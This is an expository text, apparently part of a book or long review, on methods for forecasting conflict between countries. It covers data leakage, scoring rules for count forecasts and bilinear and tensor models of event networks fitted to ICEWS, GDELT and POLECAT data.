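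Later revisions to the data can give a test information that was not available on the forecast date. Brandt, Freeman and Schrodt (2011), in *Racing Horses*, compare the problem to economic statistics, where agencies keep updating their estimates of past output. In the VIEWS contest, final death counts were available for the test years up to 2023, but only provisional ones for early 2024. Tests on the earlier years may therefore have used more accurate data than the real forecast. Event archives have this problem too. POLECAT's records for 2018 come from software that appeared years later, so nobody could have used them to make a forecast in 2018. The remedy is to save dated copies of the archive and use only the copy that existed on each forecast date.

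A model may also contain a covariate whose value would not have been known when the forecast was made. In *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of the Temporal Exponential Random Graph Model* (2015), Leifeld and Cranmer proposed comparing two families of network models by their predictions. For the version published in 2019, they fitted the models to three waves of data on friendships among adolescents and predicted the fourth. But Block, Hollway and colleagues (2019), in *"Predicting" after peeking into the future*, found that one model's inputs included how many friendships each person sent and received in the fourth wave. This is like forecasting who will attack whom in April after learning how many attacks each country will make and suffer that month. When Block and colleagues replaced these inputs, the model did no better than its rival. Leifeld and Cranmer accepted that the test was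 circular, but objected that the re-analysis had also changed other parts of the model.

Tuning on the test data is harder to spot. If a researcher tries many versions of a model on the same test years and reports the best score, part of that score is luck. Cranmer and Desmarais warn about this, but their own headline result is open to a mild form of it. They compared 36 combinations of four algorithms, three sets of predictors and three lengths of history, and picked the best on the same 23 years. According to the summary of one entry in the VIEWS contest, its designers chose how much history to use for each country by minimising error "in the test set". If that means the years 2018 to 2023, the entry's scores for those years are inflated. Its score for 2024/25 can't be inflated in this way, which is a good reason to wait for new data before judging a model.

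Leakage has changed conclusions in conflict research. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on predicting civil war that shared their code and data. They found leakage in four, which nobody could have detected from the papers alone. These were the only four that claimed complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a much older method. Correcting the errors eliminated that advantage in three papers and reduced it from 0.14 to 0.01 in the fourth, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecast scores 1. One of the four, which Cranmer and Desmarais had cited as evidence for machine learning, had filled in missing values using the training and test data together.

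### Scoring a forecast of counts

Suppose one pair of countries had 4 events last month and has 7 this month. The persistence baseline, which repeats the previous period's count, predicts 4, and a model predicts 6. A second pair goes from 0 events to 1. Persistence predicts 0, and a smoothed version predicts 0.2.

| Forecast | Predicted rate | Actual events | Squared error | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
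| First dyad, persistence | 4 | 7 | 9 | −2.82 |
| First dyad, model | 6 | 7 | 1 | −1.98 |
| Second dyad, persistence | 0 | 1 | 1 | minus infinity |
| Second dyad, smoothed | 0.2 | 1 | 0.64 | −1.81 |

Squared error is the square of the difference between the predicted and actual counts, usually averaged over all cells. The score depends on how well a forecast estimates the mean, and nothing else about the forecast affects it. A month with a 1% chance of 120 deaths, an example from Hegre and colleagues, has a mean of 1.2. A month with an 80% chance of one death and a 20% chance of two has the same mean, but only the first month calls for a warning. Absolute error, the size of the difference, is worse for quiet dyads. If a dyad has a 40% chance of one event and otherwise has none, forecasting 0 gives an average error of 0.4, while forecasting the true mean of 0.4 gives 0.48.

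The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. If the forecast is a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts, with rate μ, and y events occur, then

log score = y × log μ − μ − log(y!).

For the first dyad under persistence, this is 7 × 1.386 − 4 − 8.525, or −2.82. Scores closer to zero are better. The model's score is 0.84 higher, so it gave the actual count 2.3 times as much probability as persistence did.

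In the second dyad, the persistence forecast gave an event zero probability, and one happened. Its score is therefore minus infinity, and so is its average over the whole test, however good its other forecasts were. Any model that gives every dyad a positive rate would then beat persistence, so beating it would not show that a model forecasts well. A fair baseline needs smoothing, for example by mixing last month's count with a longer average.

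The amount of smoothing matters as well. If the researcher replaces zero with a rate of one in a million, the second dyad scores −13.8 instead of −1.81. That 12-point difference outweighs 14 improvements like the one in the first dyad. Researchers should therefore choose the smoothing on the training data, with as much care as they give their own model. Forecasts made by simulation can also score infinitely badly, as *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) points out, if the actual count never came up in the simulated samples.

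The log score is a proper score, meaning that forecasters can't expect to do better by reporting something other than what they believe. The ranked probability score is also proper, and it stays finite. For every whole number k, it takes the forecast probability of at most k events, subtracts 1 if at most k events happened and 0 otherwise, and squares the result. The score is the sum of these squares, so lower is better. In the second dyad, the persistence forecast scores 1 and the smoothed forecast about 0.67. Studies of conflict often use the continuous version (CRPS).

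Forecasts should also be calibrated, meaning that the predicted probabilities match how often events occur. Among all the dyads given a 20% chance of an event, about 20% should have one. For counts, researchers can regress the actual numbers on the predicted ones, as *Towards reliable predictive analytics* (2023) does with simulated data. On a log scale, a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 are ideal, and a slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme. Forecasting the same long-run average for every dyad can be perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a government decide which dyads to watch. A good forecast is also sharp, meaning that it concentrates its probability on a few outcomes.

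The choice of score can change which model ranks first. In *State-Space Modeling of Time-Varying Spillovers on Networks*, every model with changing coefficients beat every model with fixed ones on the log score at every forecast horizon. On absolute error, a fixed model was slightly better at four or more steps ahead. *Conflict Forecasting with Event Data and Spatio-Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks*, a study of violence in Africa, also found that the top-ranked model depended on whether squared error or CRPS was used.

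### Rare events, rankings and exact times

Suppose 10 of 10,000 dyads go to war in a given year, and a model predicts war for 100 dyads, including 8 of those 10. Its precision, the share of its warnings that are correct, is 8%. Its recall, the share of wars it predicted, is 80%. Its accuracy is 99.06%, but a model that never predicted war would score 99.9%, so accuracy is as useless here as it was for the Colombian data.

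Most models produce probabilities, so researchers have to choose a threshold above which a probability counts as a warning. To avoid depending on one threshold, they vary it and plot precision against recall, then report the area under the curve. The older ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate, the share of peaceful dyads that the model flagged. In the example, that rate is only 0.9%, even though 92 of the 100 warnings were false.

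Cranmer and Desmarais's best model had an area of slightly over 0.07 under the precision-recall curve, while the ROC curves suggested something like 90%. Models using only past conflicts did better on precision and recall than models using only standard covariates, such as trade and alliances, but worse on ROC. The area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall, so 0.07 means that most warnings would be false alarms, however many conflicts the model caught. Cranmer and Desmarais read it as correctly predicting about 7% of the conflicts that occurred, which isn't quite right.

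Researchers usually test temporal knowledge graph models on a different question: given that Arvia will threaten some country on 17 April, which one will it be? The model ranks all the candidates, and the score depends on the rank of the right answer. If the right answer ranks 1st, 2nd and 10th in three such questions, the mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/2 + 1/10) ÷ 3, or 0.53. Hits@k is the share of questions with the right answer among the top k, so here Hits@1 is 1/3, Hits@3 is 2/3 and Hits@10 is 1.

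Mean reciprocal rank depends mostly on the very top of the list. Moving the second answer to first place raises it to 0.70, while dropping the third from 10th to 100th lowers it only to 0.50. Neither measure tests whether the model can predict that a threat will occur, because the question already assumes one.

Models of exact event times need a further check. The researcher adds up the predicted intensity between each event and the next. If the model is right, these sums behave like waiting times in a process with a constant rate of one event per unit. For example, with a constant intensity of 0.5 events a day, gaps of 1, 2 and 6 days become 0.5, 1 and 3. Converting each value x to 1 − exp(−x) should then give numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest difference between their cumulative distribution and an even one, so 0 is best.

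In one of Jian and colleagues' simulations, a model with constant rates scored 0.45 on the data used to fit it, and one with a flexible curve for each pair of nodes scored 0.06. The statistic shows whether the timing is plausible overall, but a small value doesn't mean that a particular event was predictable. Event archives give dates but not hours, so a summit that produces nine records in a day produces eight gaps of zero, which no smooth intensity can explain. *Validation of point process predictions with proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends ranking models by the log score whenever the researcher can compute it.

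### What the score is compared with, and how many tests it contains

We can judge an area under the precision-recall curve only against the area that guessing would achieve, which is the share of dyads that had an event. In Cranmer and Desmarais's data this share was well under 1% every year, so an area of 0.07 was at least seven times better than guessing. In the POLECAT conflict network the share was 7%, so an area of 0.07 would be no better than guessing.

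Guessing is also too easy to beat, because countries that fought last year are more likely to fight this year. Cranmer and Desmarais recommend a baseline that uses only the past of the outcome itself, including its network structure. In an earlier VIEWS contest on forecasting changes in deaths, most entries lost to a model that always predicted no change, and on some knowledge-graph benchmarks a baseline that copies past events is hard to beat.

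A few busy dyads can also dominate an average score. Suppose a model predicts 360 events between two great powers and 400 occur. The squared error is 1,600, as much as missing a single event in each of 1,600 quiet dyads. The log score penalizes the miss by only about 2.1 points compared with predicting 400, but that still equals the total penalty for predicting 0.2 instead of 0.1 in 21 quiet dyads where nothing happened. A researcher interested in early warning should report the quiet dyads separately.

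Large test sets also contain less evidence than they seem to. A year of forecasts for the 19,306 pairs in the weekly POLECAT networks fills just over a million test cells, but these pairs depend on one another. If n scores have an average correlation of ρ with one another, their mean is only as precise as the mean of

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

independent scores. With a correlation of just 0.01 between pairs in the same week, 19,306 pairs are worth about 99 independent ones. The million cells are then worth about 5,200, and fewer still if one week resembles the next. Cranmer and Desmarais therefore treated each year as a single observation when they calculated uncertainty. With 23 observations, the intervals for their algorithms overlapped on precision and recall, so it isn't clear which algorithm was best.

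Many studies don't report how uncertain their scores are. Kapoor and Narayanan found no significance tests or measures of uncertainty for the model comparisons in 9 of the 12 civil-war papers. One of the papers reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.85 on a test set with only 11 outbreaks of civil war, but the 95% interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95. Brandt and colleagues similarly criticized the early ICEWS forecasts, which used data from 1998 to 2004 for training and 2005 to 2006 for testing, for giving no error bounds and no reason for the split.

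### Does good prediction support a theory?

Political scientists usually test a theory by fitting a model to all their data and checking whether a variable's coefficient differs from zero. Cranmer and Desmarais object that a variable can pass this test and still barely help anyone predict events. Out-of-sample prediction reveals overfitting, lets researchers compare rival theories on the same scale, and gives a rough measure of how much a field knows.

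The best model used only the network of past conflicts, and adding standard covariates usually made predictions worse. An automatic procedure for dropping weak predictors regularly removed joint democracy, trade dependence and defensive alliances, which are all prominent in theories of war and peace.

Democracy and trade may affect war even if they add little to a forecast. If democracy keeps two countries at peace, their record of past conflict will be empty, and a model that already has this record gains little from learning that both are democracies. Cranmer and Desmarais make a related point in a footnote, warning that controlling for something that happened after a supposed cause can hide its effect. It is just as easy to mistake a good predictor for a cause. Embassy evacuations might predict war very well, but keeping the diplomats in place wouldn't prevent one.

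Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, argues that explanatory and predictive power are different and that researchers often confuse them. Block and colleagues go further and say the best predictive models tend to be primitive and explain little. The published version of their critique, *Circular specifications and "predicting" with information from the future* (2022), calls accuracy on individual links unsuitable for comparing network models. That judgment goes too far for relations between countries, because a theory that produces the right number of triangles but puts the wars between the wrong countries has missed something important.

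Northcott (2017), in *When are Purely Predictive Models Best?*, offers a better defence of prediction. He argues that an explanation needs empirical success, and that in many social sciences only purely predictive models achieve it. On this view prediction is necessary for explanation but need not be sufficient. Suppose a theory implies that threats lead to troop movements. The theory has a problem if adding threats doesn't improve forecasts of troop movements, even over a baseline that leaves out anything the threats could have affected. If adding threats does improve the forecasts, a common cause could still explain both the threats and the movements. To find out whether Arvia's threats provoke Boria, a researcher would need cases in which Arvia threatened more, or less, for reasons unrelated to Boria.

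## Regressions of each month's network on the month before

One way to forecast a network of countries is to predict each link from all the links of the month before. Economists make forecasts like this with vector autoregressions, in which each series depends on the recent past of every series in the set. Here a series is what one country did to another, month by month. The equation for Britain's hostile acts toward Iran would include last month's British acts toward Iran, but also American acts toward Iran, Brazilian acts toward Chile and everything else. If y_t is a list of all the dyads in month t, the model is

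y_t = Θ y_(t−1) + e_t,

where Θ is a table with one coefficient for every pair of dyads, and e_t is the part that the past can't predict.

With 50 countries, the list has 2,500 entries (including 50 unused ones that pair a country with itself), so Θ has 50⁴, or 6.25 million, coefficients. Each dyad's equation has about 2,500 coefficients, but fourteen years of monthly data provide fewer than 170 observations to estimate them, so infinitely many sets of coefficients would fit the data perfectly.

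### Two matrices instead of six million coefficients

Hoff (2015), in *Multilinear Tensor Regression for Longitudinal Relational Data*, made the problem manageable by writing the network as a matrix, with senders in the rows and targets in the columns. One coefficient matrix then handles the senders and another the targets:

Y_t = A Y_(t−1) Bᵀ + E_t.

For 50 countries, A and B have 2,500 entries each, so 5,000 coefficients replace 6.25 million. The model is called bilinear because it is linear in A if B is held fixed, and the other way round. For a single dyad it gives

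expected y(i,j,t) = sum over all i′ and j′ of a(i,i′) × b(j,j′) × y(i′,j′,t−1).

The coefficient a(i,i′) measures how well last month's actions by country i′ predict this month's actions by country i, and b(j,j′) measures how well last month's actions toward j′ predict this month's actions toward j. For example, the effect of American actions toward Iraq on British actions toward Iran is a(UK, US) × b(Iran, Iraq). In the diagonal entries the two countries are the same, so a(UK, UK) measures how well last month's actions by the UK predict its actions this month.

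This saving requires the strong assumption that the weight on American actions, relative to the weight on Britain's own past actions, is the same for every target. The model can't represent a Britain that joined the United States against Iraq but not against Cuba. A single coefficient also means little by itself, because doubling every entry of A and halving every entry of B leaves the predictions unchanged.

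For counts of events, researchers usually keep the same formula but use log(count + 1) as the predictor and treat the sum as the logarithm of the expected count. Suppose a(UK, US) is 0.2, the target's own entry in B is 1, and the United States directed 8 conflict events at the target last month. That adds 0.2 × log 9, or 0.44, to the logarithm of the expected British count. With all other terms fixed, the expected count is about 1.55 times what it would be if the United States had done nothing, so a forecast of 2 British acts becomes 3.1. Because of the logarithm, further American acts have less effect, and going from 8 to 17 raises the forecast by only another 15%. American acts toward the target's neighbour can also affect the forecast. If the entry of B linking the two targets is 0.1, then 8 acts toward the neighbour raise the expected British count by about 4.5%.

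Hoff tested the bilinear model on ICEWS records for the 25 most active countries over 543 weeks, from 2004 to mid-2014. He started with verbal cooperation and converted each dyad's weekly counts to a standard normal scale, so that each value measures how unusual that week's count was for the dyad. In each of ten trials, he fitted the model to 488 randomly chosen weeks and predicted the other 55.

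He compared it with two other models. The first is an additive model, which replaces the product with a(i,i′) + b(j,j′), so that an American act toward Iraq can shift British acts toward any country. The second gives every dyad its own set of sender and target coefficients. R² is the share of variation that a model accounts for, and a score of 0 means the model does no better than always predicting each dyad's average.

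| Model | Coefficients | R² on the data used to fit it | R² on held-out weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | about 1,250 | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| Bilinear | about 1,250 | 13.2% | 12.3% |
| Separate fit for each dyad | about 31,000 | 26.5% | −2.4% |

The separate fits show clear overfitting. They describe the past twice as well as the bilinear model but predict worse than a constant. The bilinear model performs almost as well on the held-out weeks as on the data used to fit it, which is good evidence that its shared coefficients capture something stable.

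This result is weaker evidence about forecasting, because Hoff held out weeks at random and computed each dyad's scale from all 543 weeks, including the held-out ones. Hoff also did not compare the model with one that uses only each dyad's own past. Such a model might reach most of the 12.3% without any information about other countries.

### Several action types, reciprocity and transitivity

Hoff then modelled all four quad classes together in a multilinear version, which adds a third matrix that measures how well each type of action predicts every other type. Threats can now help to predict airstrikes, while A and B stay the same for all four types.

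To include reciprocity, he added what the target did to the sender the week before, again in four types. For transitivity, he multiplied each third country's dealings with the sender by its dealings with the target and added up the products. The third matrix has four rows, one per type of action to predict, and twelve columns. Another pair of coefficients sets the weights on last week's data and on the average of the four weeks before that, and the weight on last week was about twice as large.

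| R² on held-out weeks | Material conflict | Material cooperation | Verbal conflict | Verbal cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bilinear models | 7.9% | 2.9% | 7.8% | 12.3% |
| Joint model of all four types | 8.9% | 3.6% | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| With reciprocity, transitivity and longer memory | 11.0% | 4.5% | 11.5% | 13.6% |

Combining the types helped most for conflict, where threats and force occur together. The last row adds three things at once, so we can't determine from the scores how much reciprocity contributed.

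On a common scale, the coefficients for the same action by the same sender a little earlier range from 0.50 to 0.68. The coefficients for an action returned in kind are 0.20 for material conflict, 0.21 for verbal conflict and 0.32 for verbal cooperation. Reciprocity had no clear effect on material cooperation, which Hoff attributes to rich countries sending aid to poor ones and getting none back. No transitivity coefficient exceeds 0.04.

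The transitivity measure may partly explain that. If Hoff computed the products from the rescaled data, as his formula implies, two countries that are both unusually quiet toward a third get a positive product, just like two that are both unusually active. The measure would then be unlikely to predict much, because it doesn't distinguish shared silence from shared activity.

The largest off-diagonal entries of A and B linked neighbours and allies. Britain's actions followed Germany's and America's, Turkey's followed Iran's, and Japan's followed South Korea's. The diagonal entries of A were on average about 35 times as large as the others, so a country's own past actions typically had far more weight than another country's.

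### Fifty economies over fourteen years

Minhas, Hoff and Ward (2015), in *Relax, Tensors Are Here*, applied the same model to political science questions, using monthly ICEWS data on the 50 largest economies from 2001 to 2014. They fitted one model to verbal and material conflict and another to verbal and material cooperation. A single model of all four types did noticeably worse, whereas Hoff had found the reverse with weekly data on 25 countries.

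A dyad's own past was again the best predictor. For example, in predicting material conflict, the coefficient on last month's material conflict was twice that on last month's verbal conflict. Reciprocity was clear for every action type, and in several cases it was about as strong as the effect of the sender's own past. One country's verbal actions toward another also predicted the other's material actions in return, and vice versa.

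Transitivity was absent from conflict and small in verbal cooperation. Minhas and colleagues find this unsurprising, since two countries fighting a third over different issues have no obvious reason to fight each other. Third countries can still matter, because the matrices A and B also describe dealings with them. In the estimated matrices, countries that had targeted Austria tended to direct conflict at Hungary later, and countries that had threatened Spain tended to direct it at Argentina.

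Any single link like these may be due to chance. Each matrix has 2,450 entries off the diagonal, and Minhas and colleagues drew a link wherever the 99% interval excluded zero, so about 12 positive links per matrix would appear by chance even if none were real. The geographical clustering is more convincing than any one pair, because chance alone wouldn't concentrate links between neighbours.

The 2015 draft reports accuracy only on the data used to fit the model, where errors were largest for pairs involving France, Germany, Britain and the United States. The abstract of the journal version, *A new approach to analyzing coevolving longitudinal networks in international relations* (Minhas, Hoff and Ward, 2016), reports no out-of-sample result either. These findings therefore describe patterns in the archive from 2001 to 2014 but don't show how well the model forecasts.

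### Explaining the coefficients by alliances and trade

The bilinear model can show that Britain's actions follow America's, but not why. Minhas and Hoff (2025), in *Decomposing Network Influence*, address this with social influence regression, in which each entry of A and B depends on facts about the two countries:

a(i,i′) = α · w(i,i′) and b(j,j′) = β · w(j,j′).

Here w is a list of covariates for a pair of countries, in this case distance, alliance, trade and verbal cooperation, and α and β hold one weight for each covariate. If the weight on alliance in α is positive, countries tend to act against the targets of their allies. The whole model is

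log of expected count(i,j,t) = θ · z(i,j,t) + αᵀ X(i,j,t) β.

The first term covers direct effects on the dyad, such as those of its own past conflict, retaliation, distance and whether both countries are democracies. For each dyad and month, X is a 4 by 4 table that sums the previous month's logged conflict counts over all dyads, with each count multiplied by the covariates linking its sender to i and its target to j. The model uses eight weights in place of the two large matrices.

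Because α and β multiply each other, ordinary regression can't estimate them together. With β held fixed, though, Xβ is a list of four known numbers, and a standard Poisson regression estimates θ and α. The next step holds α fixed and estimates θ and β. Minhas and Hoff alternate between the two steps until the estimates stop changing, which is much faster than the simulation methods used for the earlier models. Hoff points out that this kind of alternation may reach only a locally best solution, so it is sensible to try several starting values.

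The data cover monthly material conflict in ICEWS from 2005 to 2012. Countries tended to direct more conflict at countries that their allies or partners in verbal cooperation had been in conflict with a month earlier. They tended to direct slightly less at countries that their trading partners had been in conflict with a month earlier. Neighbours tended to face conflict from the same countries.

Among the direct effects, pairs of democracies had about 41% less conflict than other pairs, with other variables held constant. More trade went with more conflict, contrary to much of the literature. Minhas and Hoff call this effect small, at about 22% more conflict as trade rises from 0 to 16.49. They describe these trade values as already logged, but their calculation in a footnote takes the logarithm again. If the values are already logged, the same coefficient implies that conflict roughly triples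 over that range.

The choice of covariates also limits how the model can distinguish leaders from followers. Distance and alliance are the same in both directions, so they contribute equally to a(UK, US) and a(US, UK). Any difference in how closely each country follows the other must come from trade or verbal cooperation. The United States can still matter more in the forecasts, because it sends more events for others to follow.

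Minhas and Hoff compared the forecasts of social influence regression with those of a Poisson regression and a boosted model. The Poisson regression used similar covariates but had no network term. The boosted model is a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. In one test, they removed five random months at a time and repeated this ten times. In another, they held out the last two, three, four or five periods. Social influence regression scored best in both tests, on squared error and four measures of probability forecasts. The Poisson regression scored worst when random months were removed. The scores appear only in charts, without printed values, so the margins can only be estimated.

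The second test is closer to real forecasting, but its four held-out blocks overlap and all end in December 2012, so together they amount to little more than one test. (The article also describes five periods as five years, although the periods are months.) It is also unclear how far ahead the forecasts were made. In *Decomposing Network Dynamics*, the article's online supplement, Minhas and Hoff allow for forecasting several months either by using each newly observed month as it arrives, which is much easier, or by feeding the model its own predictions.

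The plain regression may also have been a weak baseline. In the supplement's charts, the coefficients on last month's event counts settle below 0.002, which suggests that these counts entered without logarithms. At 0.002, a dyad with 100 conflict events last month would have an expected count only 22% higher than a dyad with none, which understates how persistent conflict is. The network term does use logged counts, and its sum includes the dyad's own past. Part of social influence regression's advantage could therefore come from describing each dyad's own history better, rather than from information about third countries.

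Adding the logged count to the plain regression would settle this. The comparison also omits a persistence baseline and the original bilinear model, both of which would be useful. Without the bilinear model, we can't tell whether explaining influence by four covariates makes the forecasts better or worse than estimating every entry freely.

### Countries that change with the company they keep

He and Hoff (2017), in *Multiplicative Coevolution Regression Models for Longitudinal Networks and Nodal Attributes*, provide a more direct estimate of what other countries add to a forecast. In their model, relations between countries depend on the countries' attributes, and the attributes change with the relations. For the undirected relation y between countries i and j, and a list of attributes x for each country,

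y(i,j,t+1) = μ(i,j) + α y(i,j,t) + x(i,t)ᵀ H x(j,t) + noise,

x(i,t+1) = θ(i) + R x(i,t) + C × [sum over j of y(i,j,t) × x(j,t)] + noise.

In the first equation, α carries over last month's relation and H makes similar countries get along better. In the second, R carries over a country's attributes, and C measures what He and Hoff call contagion. If C is positive, a country's attributes move toward those of the countries it is on good terms with and away from those of its adversaries.

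The study used 112 months of ICEWS data on the 50 most active countries and summed the Goldstein scores in each dyad. The model estimated two unobserved attributes for each country from these relations. Russia and Ukraine had similar values on one attribute until the start of 2014, when their values diverged during protests against Yanukovych's government.

The forecasting test consisted of five one-month-ahead predictions, made from months 87, 92, 97, 102 and 107. The full model had the smallest squared error every time. Removing contagion increased the error by 1.5% on average, and removing both contagion and the dyad's own past increased it by 6.8%.

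Most of the 6.8% seems to come from the dyad's own past, not from the network. The better estimate of what contagion adds is 1.5%. This leaves out part of what third countries contribute, because the attributes are estimated from all of a country's relations and stay in every version. If the full model and a rival were equally good and the months were independent, the full model would predict better in all five months about once in 32 tries. So the gain may well be real, but it is small, and five months are too few to measure it well.

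### Whether the coefficients show influence

These models have led researchers to speak of influence. Minhas, Hoff and Ward (2017), in *Influence Networks in International Relations*, an early draft of the work on social influence regression, note that scholars disagree about what influence means and how to measure it. In the 2025 article, a positive a(UK, US) suggests that the United States influences Britain's future actions, "or more concretely", that American actions are predictive of British ones. But a shared cause can also make one country's actions predictive of another's, and the effect can be large.

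Suppose the American and British governments both react to a secret weapons programme in a third country, and neither pays any attention to the other. The danger from the programme rises and falls slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 from one month to the next. Each government's recorded hostility equals the danger plus some independent noise, and the danger and the noise have the same variance, which we can set to 1. Each series then has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1. In a regression of British hostility on last month's British and American hostility, the coefficients p and q solve

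2p + q = 0.9 and p + 2q = 0.9,

so both are 0.3. American actions appear to matter as much as Britain's own past, although they have no effect at all. They predict British actions because they are a second noisy measurement of the danger. The reverse regression gives the same numbers, so Britain also appears to influence the United States.

Press attention can have the same effect as the secret programme. When coverage of a country rises for several months, each government's recorded acts toward it will help predict the others'. Coding practices add to the problem. In Minhas and colleagues' data, the series for American verbal cooperation toward China and Chinese verbal cooperation toward the United States almost coincide. The two governments may be reciprocating quickly, or the data may just record each meeting once in each direction.

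A country missing from the data can have the same effect. Studies with 25 or 50 countries leave out most countries, as well as bodies such as NATO and the UN. In the invented example from earlier, if Arvia follows Cordia after one month and Boria follows Cordia after two, Arvia will appear to lead Boria in a model that omits Cordia.

Hoff's own results suggest that shared causes are present. After he fitted the model, the errors for neighbouring countries still moved together in the same week. He modelled this correlation, which gives more accurate intervals for the coefficients. But it doesn't remove a shared cause that lasts from one week to the next, like the one in the weapons example.

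Hoff also proves that, under certain conditions, an entry of A will correctly come out as zero even when the bilinear form is wrong. One sufficient condition is that the past actions of country i′ are uncorrelated with country i's present actions and with every other country's past actions. Another allows such correlations, but only if they follow a particular pattern and the true relationship is linear. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly in event data, so an entry of A can be nonzero only because the bilinear form is wrong.

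The same models can also miss real influence. If Britain joins an American air campaign within a day or two, both sets of attacks fall in the same month. The regression uses only earlier months as predictors, so it leaves the link between them unexplained. Shorter periods would help, but they would also leave many more cells empty.

Adding covariates doesn't solve the problem. The finding that countries follow their allies into conflict is equally consistent with alliances drawing governments into wars and with governments choosing allies that have the same enemies. Minhas and Hoff suggest using the model for "what if" scenarios, such as adding an alliance and seeing how the predicted conflict changes. Such a scenario is informative only if the alliance itself produces the conflict. In obesity research, He and Hoff describe a similar difficulty, where friends may have similar weights because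 of income, diet or exercise that nobody recorded.

A simple check would be to replace last month's American and British actions in the regression with the following month's. Later actions can't have influenced earlier ones, yet in the weapons example the coefficients would again be 0.3, which would expose the shared cause. If the United States really led Britain, its past actions should predict British ones clearly better than its later actions do. Passing the check still wouldn't prove influence, because news of the weapons programme might have reached Washington a month before it reached London.

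## Models that infer hidden groups and positions from monthly counts

The regressions of Hoff and of Minhas and colleagues estimate how well one named country's actions predict another's. Other models explain the same counts through hidden traits, such as membership of an informal bloc or a position on a map of international relations. If a few hidden traits account for most of the activity, a model needs far fewer numbers to describe it. Researchers can also compare the traits with what they know of history, which many treat as a second kind of test.

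### Adding up patterns

Schein, Paisley and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Poisson Tensor Factorization for Inferring Multilateral Relations*, broke the count tensor into components. Each component k has four lists of positive numbers. They describe how strongly each country takes part as a sender (s) and as a target (r), how typical each action type is (q), and how active the component is in each month (m). The expected number of actions of type a by country i toward country j in month t is

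expected y(i,j,a,t) = sum over k of s(i,k) × r(j,k) × q(a,k) × m(t,k),

and the actual count follows a Poisson distribution with that mean.

One component, estimated from GDELT for 1990 to 2007, has the two Koreas, the United States, China, Japan and Russia as its main senders and targets. Its main actions are consulting and promising to cooperate, and its activity increases from 2003. It evidently corresponds to the Six-Party Talks on North Korea's nuclear programme. A component estimated from ICEWS peaks in October 2001, when the United States invaded Afghanistan.

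Only 0.54% of the cells in the monthly ICEWS tensor for 1995 to 2012 contain an event, and ordinary estimation methods become unstable on data this sparse. Schein and colleagues therefore used prior distributions that keep most parameters near zero unless the data support larger values. The slowest step of the calculation uses only the cells that contain events, so the method can handle very large tensors.

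### Communities, topics and regimes

A component ties countries, actions and dates together. If one bloc both trades with another and threatens it, the model needs two components and has to describe both blocs twice. Schein, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Bayesian Poisson Tucker Decomposition for Learning the Structure of International Relations*, describe each bloc once and record separately how the blocs treat one another. Their formula is

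expected y(i,j,a,t) = sum over c, d, k and r of θ(i,c) × θ(j,d) × φ(a,k) × ψ(t,r) × λ(c,d,k,r).

Here θ(i,c) measures how strongly country i belongs to community c. Communities can overlap, so Venezuela can act as an oil exporter in some dealings and as a Latin American country in others. A topic k is a group of action types that tend to occur together, and φ(a,k) measures how strongly action a is associated with it. A regime r is a pattern shared by several months, and ψ(t,r) measures how strongly it applies in month t. The core table λ holds the rate at which community c directs actions of topic k at community d under regime r.

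This example uses two invented countries, Arvia and Boria, with two communities, one topic and one regime. Arvia's memberships in the communities are 2 and 0.5, and Boria's are 0.5 and 1. The table shows the calculation for Arvia's actions toward Boria.

| Arvia's community | Boria's community | Arvia × Boria × core rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 × 1 × 1.0 | 2.00 |
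| 2 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 | 0.10 |

The products add up to 2.35. If threats have a weight of 0.4 in the topic and the regime has a strength of 1.5 in March, the expected number of threats is 2.35 × 0.4 × 1.5, or 1.41. Arvia actually made two threats, and the probability of that count under the model is about 24%. With the same memberships and core table, the expected number of threats by Boria toward Arvia is 0.99. The two expected numbers differ only because community 1 acts on community 2 at a rate of 1.0, while community 2 acts on community 1 at a rate of 0.6.

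With a single regime, every rate in a month rises or falls by the same factor, so a model needs several regimes to let some relations worsen while others improve. In ICEWS data for 1995 to 2000, Schein and colleagues found 20 communities, six topics and three regimes, but one regime had much more weight than the other two. The model therefore mainly describes a stable structure in those years. Most communities were regional, although the United States and China each had a community to itself. The topics closely matched the quad classes, which the researchers had not given to the model.

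### What the 2015 and 2016 tests held out

For the 2015 test, the researchers removed a random 20% of the months and estimated the components from the rest. They then revealed part of each removed month, used it to estimate how active each component was that month, and predicted the hidden part. In some runs they hid the events among the 25 or 100 most active countries, and in others they hid everything else. They compared the model with two standard factorizations without priors, one fitted by least squares and the other by maximum likelihood under the same Poisson assumption.

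The table gives the average absolute error when the busy countries were hidden. I added the error of forecasting zero in every cell, which equals the average count. The added figures are upper limits because I assumed that all of an archive's events (about six million in ICEWS and 26 million in GDELT) took place among the countries in question.

| Hidden part | Least squares | Maximum likelihood | Model with priors | All zeros, at most |
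|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICEWS, top 25 | 34.4 | 8.37 | 1.99 | 2.3 |
| GDELT, top 25 | 52.5 | 15.5 | 8.94 | 10.0 |
| ICEWS, top 100 | 29.8 | 10.5 | 0.178 | 0.14 |
| GDELT, top 100 | 42.6 | 4.0 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

The model with priors beat both rivals easily, but with 100 countries it did worse than a forecast of zero events throughout. This is partly because absolute error favours forecasts of zero when most cells are empty. The rivals were also very weak. On ICEWS with 100 countries, their errors were at least 75 times that of the all-zero forecast. The result is good evidence that priors prevent wild predictions, but not that the model predicts events well. When the researchers hid the quieter part of each month, all three methods did about equally well.

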